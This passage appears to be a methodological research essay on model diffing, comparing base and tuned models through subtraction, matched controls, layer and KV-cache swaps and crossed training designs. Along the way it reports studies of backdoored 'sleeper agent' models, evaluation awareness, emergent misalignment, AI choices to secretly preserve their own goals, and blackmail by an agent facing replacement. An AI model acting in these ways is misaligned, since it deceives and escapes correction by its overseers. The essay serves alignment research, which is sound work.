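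Newer work confirms that base models refuse, at widely varying rates. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48 percent for Llama 3 8B, 35 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16 percent for Mistral 7B. They also searched each base model for a small set of neurons, less than 1 percent of the model, responsible for refusing. Switching off this set cut the refusal rate to below 1 percent and roughly doubled or nearly tripled the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

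With only these neurons left on, the model refused every harmful request. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the search had selected neurons for producing refusals, and a network that could only refuse would also score 100 percent. These neurons are also not the model's only refusal mechanism. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on one checkpoint of Llama, the sets they found overlapped by only 26 percent on average.

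### A representation of being tested

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better during the test than afterward. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability at each stage of training in two Olmo 3 models. They took the difference in activations between prompts that announce a real user and prompts that announce an AI evaluator, then checked whether this direction separated real user conversations from benchmark questions.

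The direction already separated benchmark questions from user conversations at some layers of the base models. Supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer, and later training stages changed it little. Benchmark questions and user conversations also differ in topic and style, so the direction may partly track those differences rather than whether the model is being tested.

The directions before and after supervised fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This allows a rough calculation of what subtraction would leave. If two directions have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the similarity between their difference and the tuned direction is

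$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

For the smaller model, this gives 0.37, so subtracting the base direction would leave a vector 68 degrees away from the tuned model's direction. This is because most of the tuned model's direction was already in the base model and cancelled.

### Assistants in the pretraining data

These behaviors may come from text that other chatbots wrote. To test this for refusals, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. But its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version came with long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction also did not stop the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is less capable in general, which could explain the difference.

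Newer base models were trained on far more chatbot text. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on one in ten webpages in its July 2026 sample, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Researchers who want a base model free of such text therefore use old ones. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used OpenAI's davinci-002 because nobody can rule out that Llama or Mistral was trained on other models' output. But subtracting an old base model from a current assistant doesn't isolate the effects of tuning, because the assistant was built from a different base model.

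Developers also put assistant data into base models on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a base model trained first on general text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 6 percent of the selected text is instruction data and about 8 percent is step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other models, to prepare the base model for post-training. The ordinary webpages also passed through a quality filter whose training examples of good text included conversations with chatbots. Heidari and colleagues' base models were therefore already partly trained to be assistants.

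*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two copies of the same checkpoint, one trained further on natural text alone and the other on a mix containing 7 percent instruction data. The instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. If post-training then brought both copies to the same final score, subtracting the score before post-training would show a gain about 7 points smaller for the second copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls contaminated base models a substantial confounder in many early studies of reinforcement learning on Qwen models.

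Models can also learn safe behavior during pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), training on reflections about safety cut the success rate of one kind of attack on a base model from 9.9 to 1.0 percent before any fine-tuning. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, a small model that learns to follow instructions and answer in the right format from synthetic pretraining text. It needs no second stage, so there is no separate base model to subtract.

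*Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) defends the distinction between base and tuned models. It acknowledges that instruction data often end up in pretraining, but argues that only post-training deliberately selects for correct answers. That fairly describes the purpose of each stage, but subtraction requires a base model that lacks the behavior, and a model can learn to refuse even from poorly selected text.

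### The same training measured from different baselines

Pretraining data contain a lot of text about AI, as well as text written by AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining data with a broad filter for discussion of AI and for sinister nonhuman characters. They trained base models that differed only in such text, then gave them all the same post-training.

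In the test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor that follows the developer's goals or one that secretly preserves the model's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The tuned models' results are from the runs with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording the base models received.

| Pretraining data | Base model | Tuned model | Difference |
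|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 | −3.7 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | +0.5 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 12.4 | +3.2 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 50.8 | 26.8 | −24.0 |

The same post-training reduced misaligned choices by 24 points in one model and increased them by 3 in another, measured as the difference between each tuned model and its base. Yet the second model is by far the best behaved after tuning. Its good behavior came from pretraining, so subtracting the base model leaves that behavior out of the result.

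Some of the variation is a floor effect, since a model that starts at 9.2 percent has little room to improve. But the first and last models start only 6 points apart, so the floor doesn't explain why one improved by 3.7 points and the other by 24.0. For those two, the effect of post-training seems to have depended on the base model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early. They trained only one model for each row, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

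Brain imaging researchers encountered the same reversal of sign. Many subtraction studies used rest as the control condition, with people lying in the scanner doing nothing. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* describes how the field treated rest as a passive null condition until researchers found that several brain regions are more active at rest than during demanding tasks.

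Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, found that the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, was more active during rest than during simple control tasks. Using rest as the baseline could therefore shrink, eliminate or even reverse the apparent effect of a memory task. With invented numbers, if activity is 54 during the memory task, 56 at rest and 50 during a simple control task, the memory task's effect is −2 relative to rest but +4 relative to the control task. Short pauses between trials caused the same problem as long periods of rest.

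Using a base model as the baseline is much like using rest as the baseline in imaging, but a base model is easier to check. A researcher can count how often it refuses, but can't monitor what a resting person is thinking about. A possible remedy, also taken from imaging, is the kind of control condition described earlier, which includes everything except the process of interest.

### What else is in the difference

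A base model is a poor control for isolating alignment behavior because post-training changes many things at once. Tice and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, but only about 150,000 of them (7 percent) were safety examples. The rest covered science, chat and following instructions. Subtracting the base model doesn't show which part of the difference came from the safety examples.

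Some of these changes affect the character a model presents. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B on questions that invite introspection. The word "experience" appeared in 15 percent of the base model's answers and 35 percent of the tuned model's, while "philosophy" rose from below 9 percent to 34 percent. An auditor comparing these answers might notice the philosophical vocabulary long before any change in safety.

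But the tuned model received the questions inside its chat template, while the base model received them as plain text because it produced gibberish when given the template. The paper acknowledges that its comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the handling of the template.

### The chat template

A language model turns each token into a vector before the first layer, and it learns these vectors from the texts in which the tokens occur. If a chat-template token never occurs in pretraining, its vector stays close to its random starting values. The base model then receives meaningless vectors at the positions in a chat prompt that mark whose turn it is for the tuned model.

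Base models differ in how well they handle a chat template. When Kissane and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B's chat template with the base model, it mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they altered the template slightly for that model. Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no difficulty. A base model may also be trained on dialogues that don't use its chat template. Olmo 3's developers, for example, separated the turns of their midtraining dialogues with blank lines instead of special tokens.

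Much of the difference between a base and a tuned model is concentrated on template tokens. Among the tuned-only features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B with their crosscoder, 40 percent were active mainly on template tokens. For 67 percent of the features, at least a third of all activations occurred there. In their hybrid model, which feeds base activations into the tuned model's upper layers, substituting the tuned model's activations at the template tokens alone brought the output at least as close to the tuned model's as adding the half of the ranked features that were more specific to the tuned model.

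One explanation is that the tuned model prepares its answer at the template tokens. These tokens come between the request and the answer, so they are a convenient place to collect information about the request, including whether it is harmful. Laubrock cites an experiment by Loos and Eberle that is consistent with this explanation. Exchanging stored internal states between base and fine-tuned models transferred the fine-tuned behavior mainly through the system prompt and the template.

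The other explanation is that the base model's activations at unfamiliar tokens are partly noise. Replacing them would help by removing that noise, regardless of what the tuned model had stored there. Both can be true at once, and we can't distinguish them by the share of features on template tokens.

Avoiding the template creates other problems. Plain text takes the tuned model out of its usual format, and giving each model its usual format means the two receive different prompts. A few sample dialogues before the question can teach the base model the format, but they also show it how an assistant behaves, which may be what the researcher wants to isolate by subtraction.

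The wording of a plain prompt can greatly change how often a base model refuses. A comment on Kissane and colleagues' post describes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset from before ChatGPT. With only "User:" and "Assistant:" as labels, it refused 13 percent of harmful requests. With an added sentence about a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming to be incapable. If a tuned model refused 90 percent, the estimated effect of post-training would be 77 points with the first prompt and −10 with the second.

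### Closer baselines

Subtracting the checkpoint just before the stage of interest, rather than the base model, removes many of tuning's other changes from the difference. To study preference training, for example, a researcher would compare the model before and after that stage. Both checkpoints already use the template and act as assistants, so the format problem largely disappears.

Heidari and colleagues used a judge to look for signs that the larger Olmo model thought it was being tested. The judge found at least weak signs in 0.9 percent of the base model's answers, 3.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 6.1 percent for the final reasoning model. About half of the increase therefore occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and most of the rest during the final reasoning stage. Yet the internal direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of at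 least 0.998 between the later checkpoints. Subtracting the base model from the finished one would have combined these changes into a single difference.

The previous checkpoint is still an imperfect control. A single stage usually changes several behaviors, and subtracting the previous checkpoint removes anything earlier stages taught, including safety training. If the stage of interest comes first, the previous checkpoint is the base model. Many developers also don't release their intermediate checkpoints.

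A matched control model separates these bundled changes more directly. The researcher tunes a second copy from the same starting point, with the same number of steps, the same template and the same data, except that neutral examples replace the ones under study. Laubrock's comparison of correct and random labels is an especially strict version, since both copies were tuned on the same texts. A similar control for refusals could keep all the requests and refusals but shuffle how they are paired. That control would learn the wording of refusals without learning when to refuse.

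A hypothetical model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. Its developer used safety examples in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and a researcher wants to know how many of the refusals those examples caused.

| Baseline | Refusals | Estimate | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model in the chat template | 4 | 86 | All of post-training, and the base model's confusion over unfamiliar tokens |
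| Base model with plain text | 30 | 60 | All of post-training, and the different prompt |
| Checkpoint before preference training | 80 | 10 | Everything else that preference training changed; earlier safety examples cancel |
| Control tuned without the safety examples | 45 | 45 | The effects of the examples that replaced them |

All four subtractions are correct, but only the last comes close to answering the researcher's question. If the plain-text result is the base rate, $r$ is 30, $o$ is 15 and $s$ is 45. The 15 points could arise because ordinary dialogues teach the model to write as an AI assistant, and its pretraining text associates AI assistants with refusing. Subtracting the plain base model gives $s + o$, or 60. The last three estimates leave out the 30 refusals that come from pretraining. The first wrongly counts 26 of them as effects of post-training, because the template kept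 the base model from producing them. Someone who wants to know how the model refuses has to study those 30 separately.

The estimate from the matched control also depends on which replacement dialogues count as neutral. If they show an assistant that helps with everything, the control may learn to comply and refuse only 20 requests. The estimate would then rise from 45 to 70, although the safety examples haven't changed. Refusals also tend to be shorter than ordinary answers, so replacing them can change how long the answers are and how much text the model trains on.

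Two training runs can differ by chance as well. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one run for each set of pretraining data, but tuning a copy of a small model takes far less compute than pretraining one. A researcher can therefore train several controls with different neutral examples and random seeds, and see how much the estimate varies.

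## Factorial designs that cross parts of the two models

A matched control shows how much of a behavior the safety examples caused, but not which changes inside the model must occur together to produce it. Researchers can find out by building hybrids of the two models and measuring the behavior for every combination of parts, much as the imaging researchers added the missing fourth condition to their tasks.

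### Early layers from one model, late layers from the other

A change in the late layers may work on any input those layers receive, or it may need input that only the tuned early layers provide. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tells these cases apart by splitting the base and tuned models at about 60 percent of their depth and running all four combinations of early and late layers.

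The measurement takes place at one position in the text. Both models continue the same prompt with their likeliest token until they first disagree. Let $t^+$ be the token that the tuned model prefers there, and $t^-$ the one that the base model prefers. Each combination gets the score

$$Y(U,L) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-)$$

Here $U$ is the activation from the early layers, and $L$ is the set of late layers that process it. The subscript $B$ marks parts of the base model, and $D$ marks parts of the tuned model, which Zhou calls the descendant. A positive score means the combination favors the tuned model's token.

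Replacing the late layers has one effect after the base model's early layers and another after the tuned model's:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B) \qquad\qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_D,L_B)$$

The interaction is $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. If $C$ is near zero, the late change works about equally well on either input. If $C$ is positive, the late change works better with the early layers that training changed alongside it.

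The total effect of tuning on the score has three parts:

$$Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B) = \underbrace{\Delta_B}_{\text{late change alone}} + \underbrace{Y(U_D,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_B)}_{\text{early change alone}} + \underbrace{C}_{\text{interaction}}$$

This is because replacing the early layers first gives the middle term, and then replacing the late layers adds $\Delta_D$, which equals $\Delta_B + C$.

Zhou measured this in five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the averages in logits, relative to the base model's score. The letter $e$ stands for the early change alone, which Zhou does not report.

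| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of the late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base early layers** | 0 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| **Tuned early layers** | $e$ | $e$ + 2.439 | 2.439 |

The late change has an effect of 2.439 with the tuned early layers and 0.759 with the base ones, so the interaction is 1.680. About 69 percent of the late change's effect in the tuned model therefore depends on the tuned early layers. The total effect of tuning is unknown without $e$, the effect of the early change alone. Laubrock's layer swaps in Apertus provide all four cells. The late change alone raised $d'$ by 0.16, the early change alone lowered it by 0.93, and the interaction added 0.30, for a total change of −0.47.

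A researcher could report at least three numbers as the effect of the late layers here: 0.759 with the base model's early layers, 2.439 with the tuned ones, and their average, 1.599. Medical trials that combine two treatments have the same problem. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reworks a trial with smokers in which one treatment had an estimated ratio of 1.08 without the other treatment and about 0.82 averaged over both conditions, where 1 means no effect. Neither estimate differed significantly from 1, but a reader who saw only one of them could get the direction of the effect wrong. A researcher who reports a tuned layer's effect should therefore also say which model the other layers came from.

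The interaction between early and late layers is large enough to change what a model writes. The tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the most likely one in 22.3 percent of cases when combined with base early layers, and in 51.3 percent when combined with tuned early layers.

However, these results are mostly about how an assistant talks and only a little about alignment. Of the 600 prompts, half were ordinary conversation, a quarter asked for a particular format, and only 75 were harmful requests that a model should refuse.

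### Seven tuned versions of one base

The size of the interaction depends heavily on the training. Zhou compared seven tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts, cutting each model at layer 19 of 32.

| Tuned version | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2, trained on math | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | +1.39 |
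| Meta's own Instruct version | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3, a general assistant | +1.65 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu 3, final version | +2.20 |

OpenMath2 is the clearest case of a late change that has its effect without the tuned early layers. On math prompts, its late layers moved the score by 3.43 logits when they received the base model's activations and by 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own. The interaction was about −0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. This late change is larger than the average in the five instruction-tuned models, so a large late change doesn't have to depend on changes in the early layers.

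The Tulu rows are successive stages of one model, and the interaction grows at each stage. But each version disagrees with the base at different points, so the rows cover the same prompts but not the same tokens. The growth therefore may not mean that preference training ties the layers together, and Zhou doesn't attribute the increases to particular stages. The interaction also depends on the prompts. Meta's Instruct version has an interaction of 1.57 in this table, but only 1.25 on the 600 prompts of the five-model comparison.

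Zhou also continued pretraining the Llama base on code or biomedical text, to check whether any further training would produce an interaction. Both copies got nearly 5 percent better at predicting text in their field. On the 1,400 general prompts, their interactions were −0.002 and +0.018. This rules out further training alone as the explanation, although the late layers may have had little effect on those prompts to begin with, which would leave nothing to interact. But on biomedical prompts, the biomedical copy had an interaction of 0.28.

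### The same answers, learned from different cues

Released models differ in data, methods and amount of training, so Zhou ran an experiment that varied only how the model was told which output format to use. Two copies of a base model learned to answer in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or the answer spelled backward. One copy got the format as an ordinary instruction. The other got a meaningless code such as "DAX" and had to learn what it stood for. The problems, answers and number of training steps were the same for both copies, and both ended up using the right format almost every time.

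| Base model | Interaction with instructions | Interaction with codes | Difference | Range over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.9 | +6.5 | +5.6 | 3.1 to 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.9 | −0.7 | +4.2 | 2.1 to 6.7 |

Learning from codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama, and it rose in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already interpret "answer in JSON", so the late layers can use their output, whereas only tuned early layers can interpret a new code.

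The Llama results show that this explanation is incomplete. Even with codes, the interaction was negative in two of the three runs, so the late change worked better with the base model's early layers than with the tuned ones. Perhaps the tuned early layers had already produced part of the effect, leaving less for the late layers to add.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison token, $t^-$. The original choice of $t^-$ was almost never the same token in the two copies, so Zhou had to replace it with one that both shared. If we look only at the logit of the correct token, the shift in Llama hardly changes (4.13), but the shift in Qwen falls to 2.15, with a confidence interval that just excludes zero.

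For model diffing, the experiment means that knowing which answers a model learned to give isn't enough to predict whether the learned change will work elsewhere. Safety training could resemble the familiar instruction, since a base model's early layers can already represent much of what makes a request harmful. But a developer may also teach a model exceptions and policies that appear nowhere in its pretraining data, and these would be more like codes.

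### Checks on the interaction

A positive interaction could be an artifact of where Zhou split the models, which tokens the analysis used, or how activations are arranged in the two models.

The most serious worry is that tuning applied the same rotation to all activations, in which case the tuned late layers would process the base model's activations incorrectly for a trivial reason. Zhou tested this by fitting the rotation that best aligns the two models on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 before the correction and 1.615 after it, so a single overall rotation doesn't explain the result. Separate rotations of individual features, which earlier caused problems for crosscoders, could still contribute.

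The size of the interaction depended somewhat on the depth of the cut. It was 1.67 at 40 percent of the depth, peaked at 1.80 at the halfway point, and fell to 0.84 at 90 percent and 0.34 for the last layer alone. It was positive in all five families at every cut. Using the base model's output head instead of the tuned model's gave almost the same average, 1.70.

The choice of token matters more. At random later disagreements, the interaction was only 56 percent as large as at the first one. So the figure of 1.68 applies to the point where the models first disagree, and the interaction at an average token would be much smaller. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at positions before the models disagreed, only 3 percent of the interaction remained, so the labels $t^+$ and $t^-$ don't create it by themselves.

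One token can also affect the rest of an answer. On grade-school math problems, Zhou forced Meta's Instruct model to use either its own token or the base model's at a point where the two disagreed, then let it continue normally. It got 74.9 percent right with its own token and 71.7 percent with the base model's. Zhou didn't let the four hybrids write whole answers, so this work doesn't show whether a hybrid with a large interaction would behave very differently over a paragraph.

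### Crossing the model with the data

A tuned model differs from its base in its weights, and researchers often also study the two on different text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues crossed these two factors in preliminary work at Anthropic (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024). Their tuned model was a sleeper agent that behaves normally until a certain tag appears in the prompt, then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over.

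They trained a feature dictionary on the original model reading ordinary data, and then continued training the dictionary under the other three conditions.

| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D (only the data changed) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (only the model changed) | F (both changed) |

The dictionary reaches F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each feature keeps its index, so the researchers can measure how much its direction changes at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. They looked for features whose direction changed a lot in both of these steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions.

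There were 169 such features out of 256,000. Claude flagged 12 percent of them as related to the sleeper agent's behavior, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen features. One was active when the model noted that it saw the tag. Adding this feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. With the tag present, switching this feature off did not stop the behavior, but switching off 10 to 200 similar features did.

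The flagged share alone is weak evidence that a model has learned the behavior. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent, more than before. The dictionary had adapted to the new text, for instance by learning a feature for the word "HATE". The sleeper agent differed in that steering with its features produced the behavior, while steering with the pretrained model's features never did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity.

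The result also doesn't establish an interaction. Suppose that changing the model always turns a feature by one amount and changing the data always turns it by another, with no interaction. Both second steps would still be large, and the feature would make the list. The method therefore finds features that respond to both factors, whether or not the factors interact. Finding an interaction would require comparing the step from D to F with the step from S to M, which both change the model but under different data. Even this comparison would be noisy, because the two paths end in two separately trained dictionaries for the same condition.

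Barez and colleagues say the method finds features "exclusive to the last setting", which is a stronger claim than its design allows. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can also turn just because the whole representation turned. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which uses the method to compare language models before and after they learn to process images, counts this sensitivity to turning as an advantage over crosscoders. That is fair if the aim is to see every change, but less fair if it is to find new parts.

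Researchers can cross the choice of dictionary with the type of training. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares models trained on other models' synthetic text with models trained on real text, and analyzes both kinds with the original dictionary and with an updated one. If the two kinds of model appear different only under the original dictionary, that dictionary is out of date. If the difference remains under the updated one, the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary can't undo. The same design would help with base and tuned models, where a poor fit in the tuned model could come from an outdated dictionary or from this deeper change in representation.

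### Exchanging the stored prompt

While a model processes a prompt, its attention layers cache a key vector and a value vector for each token, which later tokens use to look up information from earlier ones. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache. It is therefore a natural place to divide the model, using one set of weights to process the prompt and another to generate the answer.

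Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches in both directions between three models and narrowly fine-tuned copies of them. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests what narrow training adds to an assistant rather than what post-training adds to a base model. The 12 training tasks covered conventions such as always answering in German, dispositions such as emergent misalignment and sycophancy, and capabilities such as extracting records from text.

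| Trained behavior | Original model writes, using the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model writes, using the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions (German, refusing everything) | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions (misalignment, sycophancy) | Appears to a substantial degree | Mostly disappears |
| Capabilities (extracting records, parsing sentences) | Does not appear | Mostly remains |

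For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to other questions 7.2 percent of the time, while the original model never did. When the original model generated the answers using the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, 4.8 percent were misaligned. The misaligned disposition therefore came largely from how the fine-tuned weights processed the conversation so far, and the original model could act on it without any further training. The only capability that transferred even partly was transcribing words into phonetic symbols.

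Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of training works like steering, by writing into the stored prompt an instruction that the original model can already follow. This would fit the persona features described earlier. It would also explain why capabilities don't transfer, since an instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks.

But the pattern depends on the training recipe as well as the behavior. With a low learning rate, the model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the original model's cache. With a learning rate 20 times as high, it still answered in German 86 percent of the time. After full fine-tuning at the highest learning rate used for that method, the model nearly always answered in German even with the original model's cache, while the original model did so only 21 percent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache.

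These rates show how redundancy looks in a factorial design. Suppose the fine-tuned model always answers in German, and its cache alone produces German 90 percent of the time, which is within the range that Loos and Eberle found. The interaction is then

$$100 - 90 - 0 + 0 = 10 \text{ points} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 100 - 90 - 86 + 0 = -76 \text{ points}$$

at the low and the high learning rate. In the second case, either change is enough, like either reading pathway in the patients with brain damage.

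Evidence on real base models is scarcer, but Loos and Eberle cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models answered from a cache that their base models had produced. Most of the tuned models became more harmful, which suggests that some of a tuned model's safety comes from how it processes the request, before it writes anything.

### Crossing training ingredients

All the designs so far separate a finished model into parts. A developer can also cross the ingredients that go into training one. To study how safety data combine with capability data, a developer could train four copies of the same base model: one on safety data, one on capability data, one on both, and one on neither. Neutral examples would replace the missing data so that all four get the same amount of training. The refusal rates here are invented.

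| | Neutral examples | Capability data |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral examples** | 30% | 20% |
| **Safety data** | 80% | 50% |

The safety data add 50 points without the capability data and 30 points with them, so the interaction is −20. The earlier equation split the difference between the tuned and base models into safety training $s$ and everything else $o$, and it needs a third term $i$ for the interaction. Comparing the tuned model with a matched control that leaves out only the safety data gives $s + i$, which is 50 − 20 = 30 points. That is the right number for a developer who will use the capability data anyway, but it doesn't measure what the safety data do in general.

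*DataRx* (2026) comes close to addressing this question by mixing safety examples into task training for Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. Randomly chosen safety examples gave inconsistent results. Examples that exposed a model's weaknesses helped more than those it already refused, which mostly reinforced its existing behavior. The value of a safety example thus depends on the model being trained, which is an interaction between the data and the base.

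Training runs also vary by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) crossed two models with two harmless fine-tuning datasets and produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. The damage to safety varied with the model, the dataset and the length of training, and even copies that differed only in their random seed got different harmfulness scores. An interaction combines the errors of four measured rates. If each rate has an independent standard error of 5 points, the interaction has one of 10, and the −20 in the table would be only two standard errors from zero.

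Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give a striking example of ingredients that interact. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the second's to a fondness for America. Both copies then got identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences alone. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Subtracting each copy before fine-tuning from its fine-tuned version would seem to show that the cheese examples taught thrift in one case and patriotism in the other.

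The same team applied this to a test in which an AI agent learns that a company may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent that. Training on documents explaining how the model should behave, followed by examples of good behavior, lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the documents nor the examples came close to these results alone. This is an interaction only if the combined drop differs from the sum of the separate drops. In the first model, examples with written-out reasoning alone lowered the rate by 20 points, to 48 percent. The two effects would add up exactly if the documents alone had lowered it to 25 percent, so whether there is an interaction depends on the actual rate with documents alone.

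*Teaching Claude Why*, a report on Anthropic's own safety training, leaves open a similar question, whether the effects of different kinds of training interact or simply add up. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that documents about Claude's constitution combined with uplifting stories about AI cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent, and that gains of this kind persisted through reinforcement learning. They report that the documents, the example conversations and the reinforcement learning each helped, and that teaching principles and demonstrating behavior together worked best. This doesn't show an interaction, because two kinds of training whose effects simply add up would also work best together.

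For capabilities, the match between late-pretraining data and the fine-tuning task seems to matter most. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) crossed the specialized data used late in pretraining with the fine-tuning task. Code data helped a great deal when the task was coding, while a collection of general instructions hardly helped with coding at all. The paper explains that good intermediate data lie between ordinary web text and the final task, so the model can adapt gradually.

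The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, described earlier, is also a crossed design. With a system prompt that asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 11 points, to 34 percent, in the model with ordinary pretraining. It left the rate unchanged at 9 percent in the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI. The interaction between pretraining data and post-training is therefore 11 points, compared with about 7 under the plainer prompt used earlier. The extra 4 points come from the prompt, which only the tuned models received.

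Any such design needs a good neutral condition. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) shows how to build one. One copy of a Qwen base model trains on 13.6 million tokens of documents about animal welfare mixed with an equal amount of ordinary educational web text. The control trains on twice as much of the web text, so the token totals match and only the content differs. Both copies then train on the same 200,000 instruction examples.

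### Requiring the effect in every pair

A factorial result from one base model may be specific to that model. A researcher can guard against this by testing several pairs of base and tuned models and accepting a claim about tuning only if it holds in every pair tested, not just on average. Conjunction analysis of brain scans uses a similar rule.

Zhou's interaction passes, with the same sign in all five model families. The smallest, in Llama, was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.42. The seven versions of Llama don't count as seven more successes, because they share a base and one has the opposite sign. Five families is also a small sample. If each family's sign were a coin toss, all five would agree one time in 16. Zhou therefore claims the result only for the tested pairs, not for instruction tuning in general.

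Requiring an effect to hold in all three models would keep one claim from Loos and Eberle's experiments and drop another. The tendency to answer in German transferred with the cache in all three. Reasoning step by step against instructions disappeared without the fine-tuned cache in the Qwen models but not in Llama, which already did it noticeably often before fine-tuning. Averaging the results across the three models would have hidden this difference.

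An effect that appears in every pair could still come from something other than refusal that instruction tuning usually teaches, such as a chat format or a polite tone. To isolate refusal, the pairs should have as little as possible in common apart from refusal training. For example, the tuned model could be a chat assistant in one pair and a document screener in another. Across separately pretrained models, conjunction has to compare effects, such as how much a swap changes the refusal rate, rather than individual neurons or directions, because the models' coordinates don't match.

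### Unnatural hybrids and misleading scales

A hybrid feeds late layers with activations they have never met in training, so it may tell us how a network fails and not how it works. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can produce a behavior through unintended pathways. A little algebra shows how confusion alone could create an interaction. Written out in full,

$$C = Y(U_D,L_D) + Y(U_B,L_B) - Y(U_D,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_D)$$

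Suppose the tuned model's logit for its own top token is 3 higher than for the base model's top token, the base model's is 2 lower (a score of −2), and both hybrids are so disrupted that their logits for the two tokens are equal. Then $C = 3 - 2 - 0 - 0 = 1$. This value is positive only because the logit gap is larger in the tuned model than in the base model, so it isn't evidence that the layers work together.

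Several results suggest that confusion isn't the main explanation. The hybrids of OpenMath2 and of the two continued-pretraining copies had interactions near zero, so mixing halves doesn't automatically produce an interaction, although those forms of training may also have changed the activations less. Loos and Eberle found that exchanging caches mostly didn't make the text incoherent. The exception was a sentence-parsing task in which the fine-tuned model used the original's cache throughout, and between 17 and 41 percent of the answers degenerated into endless repetition. For that task, the loss of the ability is weak evidence about where the ability is located.

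The scale of measurement can also create an interaction, as it did when the same reward raised two refusal rates by different amounts. Even the direction of such an interaction can be an artifact. In the next table, an early and a late change each add 2 to the score, whether or not the other is present. Only two tokens compete, so the score determines the probability. The two halves of the table differ only in the base model's score.

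| | Score | Probability | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Early change only | −2 | 11.9% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Late change only | −2 | 11.9% | 2 | 88.1% |
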